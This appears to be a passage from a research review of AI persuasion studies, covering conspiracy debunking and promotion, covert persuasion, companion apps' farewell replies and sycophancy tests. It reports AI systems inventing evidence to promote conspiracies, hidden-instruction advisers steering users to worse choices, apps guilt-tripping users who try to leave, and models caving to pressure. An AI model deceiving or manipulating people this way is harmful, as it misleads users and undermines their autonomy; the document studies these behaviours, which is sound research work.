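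The AI had instructions to use the same strategy with everyone, which was to explain what a donation achieves in practice. It could adjust the details to the conversation, but it won without choosing a different strategy for each person. The canvassers may be better in person than by text. Giving up part of a small bonus is also easier than setting up a monthly payment.

Most of the persuasion had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the targets again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy proposals, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The targets were also paid strangers, and AI's effects are much weaker in ordinary use.

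### Answering each believer's own evidence

People who hold a conspiracy belief are a harder test, because they usually have reasons ready. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. They then discussed it with a chatbot, later known as DebunkBot, running on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot received each person's explanation and rating of the theory, with instructions to persuade them on the basis of their own reasoning. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports a smaller fall among people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched and important to their identity.

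One participant believed that Jews control the media. DebunkBot replied that Meta is a public company controlled by institutional investors and a board, not solely by Mark Zuckerberg, who is Jewish. The participant's belief fell from 89 to 20 out of 100, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with David Rand carried by To Vima. A general lecture on antisemitism might have missed the example this person found convincing. The same research programme has since tried the approach on theories about unfolding events, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026).

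*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. Its two experiments had 2,193 participants, whose initial belief averaged about 81 out of 100.

| Experiment and condition | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
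| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People warned that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Reactance theory suggests that people resist more when they know someone is trying to change their minds. Belief did fall slightly less among people who got the warning, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it can't rule out modest reactance.

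Halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken their effect, which seems to conflict with the expert contest. But the shorter replies still contained two-thirds as many claims as usual, whereas the constrained AI in the contest made only a third as many. It may also matter that a believer has given specific reasons. One fact that answers those reasons could persuade them more than several that don't, while someone with a vague opinion about a policy may have no objection to answer.

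The single message is the best evidence on turn-by-turn adaptation. It had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The AI writes it after reading the person's reasons, so it adapts once by answering their stated objections, but it doesn't respond to what the person says next. Responding to those later replies seems to add little here, and some of the added effect may just come from reading more arguments.

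Other studies disagree about how much conversation adds. In the levers study, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised messages nor interactive exchanges were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. All of these comparisons change several things at once, because a conversation gives people more text and more time to think as well as answers to their objections.

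A better test would give every believer the same kind of tailored opening message and then wait for their objection. Half would get a reply that answers it, and half would get an equally long reply with new evidence on another point. If the first group changed their minds more, the benefit would have to come from answering the objection.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Answering people's doubts with apparent facts can also make their beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie.

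| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. In general, corrections left people less convinced than they had been at the start.

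Participants couldn't easily spot lies. They rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. In the expert contest, too, a persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether targets felt that the persuader had made things up. A persuader can therefore answer an objection with an invented fact and still seem helpful.

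Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context. GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't promote conspiracy theories. When told to, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

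These participants had no firm position to defend, so the experiment doesn't show that models could persuade committed sceptics. Participants were also more careful in public than in private. Far fewer were willing to share a social media post supporting a theory after hearing arguments against it, while arguments for it made them only slightly more willing, if at all.

### People who dismissed the chatbot

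Average changes in belief don't show which people wouldn't engage. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe some of them in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, drawing on their own study of the original DebunkBot transcripts (Brown was the lead author). That study combined statistical modelling with close reading and found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in a theory.

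Some of these participants treated the chatbot as naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Others said that liberals program all chatbots, or that they didn't trust the official sources it relied on. A few were openly hostile, including one who complained of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses" and told the chatbot to go away.

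These replies all attack the source rather than a particular fact, so another fact from the same source is unlikely to help. A persuader might do better by asking which sources the person trusts, or by admitting that governments sometimes lie and then explaining why this case is different. Wardle and colleagues point out that such conversations could even strengthen the person's belief or their distrust of AI in general. That is a reasonable worry, but the transcripts alone can't show that it happens.

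Wardle and colleagues found that, besides listing facts, DebunkBot often asked open questions, affirmed what people said, reflected it back and summarised it. These are standard techniques of motivational interviewing, although the bot's instructions never mentioned the method. They don't report whether it used these techniques more with hostile people, so we can't tell whether it was adapting to them.

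On average, these techniques seem to contribute little. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no link between rapport-building and belief change. Telling the AI to inform instead of persuade sharply reduced its rapport-building without weakening its effect on beliefs. But a technique that has no effect on most believers could still keep an angry one in the conversation. Tone may also matter. Rand said in the interview that a condescending DebunkBot was somewhat less effective than a neutral or affirming one, but only when people knew it was an AI.

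Distrust makes a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's party reduced the conversation's corrective effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, so people can still learn from a source they distrust.

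When Costello and colleagues asked unpersuaded people why the AI had failed to convince them, many said its arguments lacked depth or evidence, while others thought it was biased. More evidence could address the first complaint but not the second, so a persuader that answers all resistance with more facts will handle only some of it well.

Models may tend to push harder when people challenge them. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a language model's answer to a business problem. The harder they challenged the answer, the harder the model defended it. This could pass the first test of adaptation, because the model was reacting to their behaviour. It fails the fit test, because people who are checking an answer need the model to reconsider it.

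### When people don't bother to argue

People may argue less with AI than with other people. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

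One DebunkBot participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." This is much the same belief, but the participant treated it as a reason to reject the conversation. The difference may be how much people care about the topic. Someone with a mild preference for morning exercise can stop arguing and go along with the AI, while someone deeply invested in a conspiracy theory may give up the argument but still believe the theory.

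Whether a chatbot is labeled as an AI or a human doesn't always matter. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which conspiracy believers changed their minds about as much when they thought DebunkBot was a human expert. The label doesn't easily explain AI's lead in the expert contest either, because nobody told targets whether their partner was human. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could also reduce arguing because its long, rapid messages leave people less chance to think of objections.

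A persuader has more trouble adapting to a target who argues less, because there is less to respond to. A target who stops objecting may agree, or may have decided that the discussion is pointless. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* used a platform called PersuasionTrace to collect belief ratings after each of the persuader's messages, and these ratings can be used to distinguish the two cases.

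The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups. In one, 44 people changed by about 4 points out of 100 on average. In the other, 40 people changed by about 44 points, with a large shift early on and a partial return later. The sorting method produces as many groups as researchers ask for, so people may vary along a continuous range rather than fall into two distinct types. The early shift contrasts with the synthetic conversations described earlier, in which simulated targets stayed sceptical until the last turn or two.

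If many people shift early and then drift back, a persuader that keeps adding arguments may achieve nothing more and could lose some of its early gains. Appeals to authority may also work less well than other arguments, since people whose persuader used more of them tended to change less, both in a sample of 32 and in an older set of 750 conversations. This is only a correlation, but it fits with DebunkBot's trouble with people who distrust official sources.

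PersuasionTrace uses these findings to build a more realistic simulated target. The target stores probabilities for several related beliefs, for instance that short videos damage attention and that social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims, and each claim raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs it relates to. How much they change depends on the claim's relevance and strength, and on whether the target responds more to logic, emotion or authority. A language model then writes the target's reply based on the updated beliefs.

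An AI judge gave these targets 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulated target. The ordinary target also gave in too easily to a naive persuader.

The human records could also show whether GPT-5, the persuader, adapts. It saw what people wrote but had to infer what they believed. If it changed its approach more often after a message that hadn't changed the person's belief, it would seem to be detecting resistance that the person hadn't stated.

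## People who ignore the subject or try to leave

Participants in the experiments on policy debates and conspiracy theories had all agreed to talk. Omar has never thought about blood donation and wouldn't sign up to discuss it, and Ruth might make an excuse to hang up. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to get the attention of people like Omar and decide what to do when people like Ruth try to leave.

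### Waiting for the subject to come up

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 participants. One group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

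Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a binary question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

The secret arguments could have achieved so little because few people heard them or because they were weak. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make a similar distinction, which they take from the political scientist John Zaller. People have to receive a message before they can accept it. For a whole group,

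average effect = share who receive the arguments × average effect on those who do.

The table shows how strong the secret arguments must have been to produce an average shift of 0.034, depending on how many people heard them.

| Share of the group who heard the arguments | Average effect on those people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

The secret arguments were about as persuasive as the open conversation if one person in ten raised the policy, but only about a tenth as persuasive if everyone did. The experiment's evidence about hidden persuasion therefore depends heavily on how often the policy came up.

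Data on ordinary use suggest that the subject wouldn't come up often. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom said they used AI most often for productivity. It also cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up 77% of use. Some of those searches presumably concern politics, but any one economic policy must be a tiny part of the total.

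The arguments may have been weaker too. Someone who asks about a tax while writing an essay wants an answer, and a chatbot hiding its purpose can't easily argue the point for ten turns. Some of the effect may also have faded before the experiment ended. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of one conversation remained a month later. At that rate, a shift of 0.36 would still be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, so fading can explain only part of a tenfold gap.

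Comparison with the unmodified chatbot is a good way to separate how persuasive the arguments are from how many users hear them. Both chatbots should behave the same until the policy first comes up, so the users who raise it should be similar in the two groups. Comparing only those users across the groups would show how well the arguments worked on people who heard them. Comparing them with users in their own group who never mentioned the policy would be misleading, since people who bring up a policy probably care more about it to begin with.

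Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is fair for chatbots that wait for an opening. A chatbot that raised the policy itself would reach more people, though they might notice or change the subject. Hidden persuasion could also still do harm, since a shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close vote. But with roughly a thousand people in each group, chance alone could plausibly produce a difference that small.

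The experiment shows little about how to persuade indifferent people, because the chatbot rarely had to. Someone who doesn't care about a policy, like Omar, is unlikely to mention it, so he would probably have heard no arguments during the eight weeks.

### Changing opinions and getting signatures

A persuader who gets someone's attention may want them to act as well as change their opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested both in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates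 from the organisation behind the petition.

Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the first experiment, they also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus.

However, the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only .05 between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was .18.

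These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on so few points. In the first experiment, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.5 to .5. The correlations also compare approaches, not individuals, so they don't show that changing someone's mind has no effect on whether that person signs.

The results for facts are more convincing. In the first experiment, models prompted to focus on information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other prompts, but both had about the same effect on signing. In the second, this strategy was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points while the others averaged about 20. How much people said they had learned also correlated closely with changes in opinion but not with signing.

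One likely reason is that the two effects occurred mainly in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who already supported it. Facts may persuade opponents, but supporters who haven't signed need a reason to sign now.

Ruth is in a similar position, because she already thinks donating blood is a wonderful idea. More figures on shortages would probably do less for her than help planning when and where to go. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions, and a strategy based on them raised petition signing by 21.2 points. But signing a petition is quicker and less unpleasant than giving blood. The participants were also paid to stay in the conversation, whereas the avoidant targets in PersuArena could leave undecided and often did.

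The experiment also included a limited test of adaptation, a "Mega" strategy that gave the model all the other strategies and let it choose among them during the conversation. This raised signing by 23.7 points, more than any single strategy, but the small lead over implementation intentions could be due to chance. Using more tactics may also have helped, whether or not the model chose them to suit the person. Researchers could test whether the choice mattered by having another model use the same tactics in a random order.

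Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may matter more than finding the right technique, because all eight strategies worked and their effects on signing differed fairly little. This fits the field experiment, where an open conversation was effective but most users of an ordinary chatbot would never have one.

### Where is the influence outside experiments?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI's influence isn't visible in elections, though it should be if AI can persuade better than experts. He calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default.

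Tadepalli's main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans might have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did about four points better than predicted in key races.

This is weak evidence about conversation, because an advertisement can't answer anyone's objections. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. An effect of 1 percentage point, like the one in Kalla's experiment, would be undetectable in an election where the polls were off by 4 points.

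Text messages provide more relevant evidence. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, and Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* for one campaign's results. Of the voters it contacted, 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign texted 100,000 people at that reply rate and persuaded those who replied as effectively as Kalla's open conversation did, it would get 1,700 replies and change about 360 answers, or 0.36% of everyone it contacted. This assumes that all 1,700 hold a full conversation, but many probably reply only once. CBS News also reports that campaigns used AI texting to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

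Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence campaigns run from abroad. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns covered five operations that used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, so the model had no resistance to adapt to.

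Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, takes a similar but milder view. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the easy part. He says it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder to change a view they already hold. He accepts that AI can persuade people but expects these obstacles to limit its influence for the foreseeable future.

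The need for attention makes persuasion more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* adds that traditional methods are currently easier to scale. The chatbot in that research ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models might be cheaper per voter if they persuade more of the people they reach, though they would still need people to reply.

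People may be influenced without noticing it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted participants' preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet more than three-quarters of participants called them helpful.

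So people are poor at spotting hidden influence, and a lack of user complaints is no evidence that it is absent. Kalla's experiment measured attitudes in randomly assigned groups, so poor detection can't explain its small effect. A better explanation for the difference between the two experiments is that everyone in Sabour and Liu's consulted the adviser about the decision it was trying to influence. Hidden influence may be strong when people ask for advice on the matter and weak when the persuader has to wait for them to mention it. That would make it a greater risk in shopping and personal advice than in politics.

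Another possible reply is that AI persuasion hasn't been tested much yet. Most of the campaign money that Tadepalli counts went to advertisements, and only a few campaigns tried chatbots. The results of those few don't show what a better-designed chatbot campaign could achieve.

Campaigns could test whether texts from a chatbot increase turnout by choosing at random which voters get them. They could then use public records to compare turnout among voters who were and weren't texted, counting everyone they texted and not only the people who replied. For now, the evidence supports Tadepalli and Simon on the importance of attention, but it doesn't show that AI persuasion has had no effect on elections.

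### Users who say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, romantic partner or source of emotional support. Many of the companies that make them earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra features, so they have an incentive to keep people talking.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when users try to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. The share rose above half in long conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

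The researchers then tested how six apps reply to farewells, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract calls these real farewells. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They used new accounts or fresh conversations each time so that an app couldn't draw on earlier chats. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative and agreed almost every time.

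| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. De Freitas and colleagues had expected it not to manipulate users and take its result as evidence that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. This is plausible, but Flourish also has only one companion, focused on wellness, while PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many characters, some of whom may be clingy by design. The audit shows that an app can let people leave politely, but it doesn't show whether the other companies planned the manipulation or merely failed to prevent it.

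To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people each chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Participants then sent a farewell and received either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral goodbye and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

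| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Extra messages sent | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
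| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people longer than a friendly goodbye did. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is good evidence that the tactics caused the delay. The delay was short, averaging just over a minute and a half for the most effective tactic. Part of it is to be expected, since anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to reply and wait for the answer.

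Afterwards, people rated how they had felt when the chatbot answered their farewell. Curiosity helped to explain why they stayed after the hint. Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain the longer stays, though people may not feel guilty about leaving a chatbot after knowing it for 15 minutes. Anger was linked to sending more messages and words but not to staying longer, which suggests that angry users wrote a quick retort and left.

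These ratings are weaker evidence than the times, because people gave them after the conversation and may have misremembered how they felt. But another experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding on curiosity. After a 15-minute chat, those who got the hint rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who got an ordinary goodbye. The two groups' enjoyment was almost the same, at 57 and 58. The hint worked just as well after a five-minute chat, so it doesn't depend on building a relationship first.

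People also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to one of the manipulative messages. About 43% of them answered politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. When the chatbot asked one participant whether it mattered to them, the participant replied that it had been "more than enough". When the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, about a third reacted negatively, and one asked whether it was threatening them.

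The anger fits reactance theory, since a chatbot that refuses to let someone go obviously threatens their freedom. It also shows why conversation length can be a poor measure of persuasion. Someone who writes back to complain sends more messages than someone who leaves quietly, so an app that learned from message counts alone might learn to provoke people. The hint is harder to resist because it doesn't feel like pressure. It kept people longest and didn't make them any more likely to say they would stop using the app.

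The apps' replies responded to the farewell, but there is little sign that the apps chose tactics to suit the individual user. The manipulation appeared after only four exchanges, with no earlier history to draw on, and De Freitas and colleagues describe it as default behaviour. That description fits only loosely, because most replies weren't manipulative and the rest used several different tactics. This variety could come from chance or from the character the chatbot was playing.

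A direct test of adaptation would vary the user's reason for leaving. One user might say a child is waiting to be picked up, another that the chat has become boring, and a third that the chatbot has upset them. A chatbot that adapts to its users would let the first one go, offer the second something new and apologise to the third. If it told all three they were leaving too soon, it would be using a standard response.

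## When the language model is the one being persuaded

A persuader must answer objections as well as make arguments. If Dana tells the volunteer that hospitals charge patients for blood, the volunteer should correct her if she is wrong and agree if she is right. The same applies to a language model when a user disputes something it has written. Models often concede too easily. This tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, may be one reason simulated therapy clients agree so readily.

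### Counting both kinds of mistake

In the standard test, a model answers a question that has a known answer. A persuader, which can be a fixed script or another model, then objects, often over several turns, and researchers check whether the model changes its answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy". The second term is odd because the model is correcting a mistake.

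Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The persuader then argues for a wrong answer to each of those 60 and for the right answer to each of the other 40.

| Invented model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Always yields | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Yields at random, half the time | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 | 50 |
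| Yields only to correct objections | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100 | 40 |

If a is the share of answers that are right at the start, g the share of those that the model gives up, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, the share right at the end is

a(1 − g) + (1 − a)c.

A model that starts with 95 right answers and never yields ends with 95, so the final score can hide stubbornness. Researchers therefore need to report g and c separately. Counting every change as a fault is worse, because it penalizes the ideal model for changing 40 answers and doesn't penalize the stubborn one, which changes none. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes SycEval for this, because that earlier test's overall sycophancy rate includes changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong.

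The reason a model changes its answer also matters. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish unsupported yielding, where a model drops a right answer because the user disagrees, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that researchers should judge a change by the evidence the model had at the time. Checking only whether the new answer is correct can mislead, because a model can adopt a wrong answer from a reliable textbook or a right one from a user who gave no evidence.

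### How firm are current models?

The best models of late 2026 can be very firm when they can check the answer themselves. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model first solved the problems, then saw a correct solution from a simulated student who insisted it was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result. The table shows seven of the models.

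| Model | Solved the problem itself | Confirmed the student's correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stand firm on it. Even on problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the student's correct work 25.5% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 50.0%, compared with 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon.

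Some of these rejections may not be sycophancy. The researchers never asked neutrally about correct work, so a model that finds fault with everything would get the same score. The student also offers some evidence, since answer keys are usually right, but a model that can calculate the forces doesn't need to rely on the key. When the work contained a planted error and the student asked neutrally whether it was correct, every model found the faulty step at least 90% of the time, so the models weren't simply approving whatever the student wrote. The benchmark doesn't test what happens when a student insists that flawed work is right.

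A model that resists pressure may also resist good evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own and was right half the time. When the suggestions came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When they came from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool, the figures were 27% and 98%.

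These figures average over right and wrong suggestions, so Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least about 96% of the trusted sources' wrong suggestions. Opus 5 can have accepted at most about 54% of their right ones, even if it rejected every wrong one. Whether Sonnet 5 was too trusting depends on how far a model should prefer a textbook to its own answer, but Opus 5 clearly missed many useful corrections. A test that measured only yielding to users would have made Opus 5 look better in every respect.

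Sonnet 5 seems much harder to persuade in another study, *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, by a different team from Evoke-Sim's. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave it 308 medical questions and a clinician's opinion on each. When the two disagreed, it switched to the clinician's answer 3.5% of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 14.4% if the clinician was a specialist. It could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the prompt claimed that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases, Sonnet 5 corrected 69.5% of its wrong answers after correct advice and abandoned 11.1% of its correct ones after wrong advice.

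Differences between the two studies may explain the gap between 78% and 14.4%. Shapira and colleagues suggested the wrong answer that another model found most plausible, while Zhu and colleagues averaged over all the wrong options. The studies also differed in subject and wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that sycophancy tests usually fix the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether it names an answer, although these choices can affect the results. A model's sycophancy score is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

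### Why users' rebuttals work so well

Models are more easily swayed in conversation than when they judge two arguments side by side. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had models including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 answer multiple-choice questions, then paired their answers with different ones from other models. In one condition, a user raised the other answer as an objection. In the second, the model saw both answers at once and had to pick the more accurate one. The model's original answer was right in roughly half of the pairs.

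The models accepted the opposing answer more often when a user raised it as an objection. They also yielded more when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. A casual remark such as "The answer should be C" persuaded them more than a formal critique.

Zhu and colleagues measured how a clinician's reasoning affected the answers of GPT-4o, a much older model. GPT-4o gave up 1.2% of its right answers when the clinician simply asserted a wrong one, and 31.2% when the clinician added a plausible but invented justification. It corrected 19.6% of its wrong answers when the clinician only asserted the right one, and 93.5% when the clinician also gave sound reasoning. So GPT-4o responded to the quality of the argument, but not reliably enough to reject a well-written false one.

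Models may yield to users because training on human ratings teaches them to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The models followed the user's mistaken belief about equally often in both cases. But all of them had also been told that their score depended only on accuracy, which may have suppressed any attempt to please. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the source had some effect.

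The form of the conversation may also matter. An objection comes last and implies that something is wrong with the first answer, while a side-by-side comparison presents the two answers as equals. If this difference affects the assistant's judgment, it might do better by comparing its answer with the user's in a separate step before replying. Kim and Khashabi didn't test this remedy, but their results make it worth trying.

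### Pressure over several turns

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test that measures both kinds of mistake over three turns. The persuader argues for a wrong answer if the model's first answer is right, and for the right answer if it is wrong. It uses the same technique in all three turns, chosen from seven: evidence, logic, expert opinion, institutional authority, positive emotion, negative emotion or plain repetition. After each appeal, the researchers ask the question again in a copy of the conversation, as in PersuArena.

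The table gives results for questions on professional and academic subjects, averaged over the seven techniques.

| Model | Right at the start | Right after misleading appeals | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected by correct appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 27.3% | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 12.4% | 71.3% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 12.9% | 67.8% | 85.0% |
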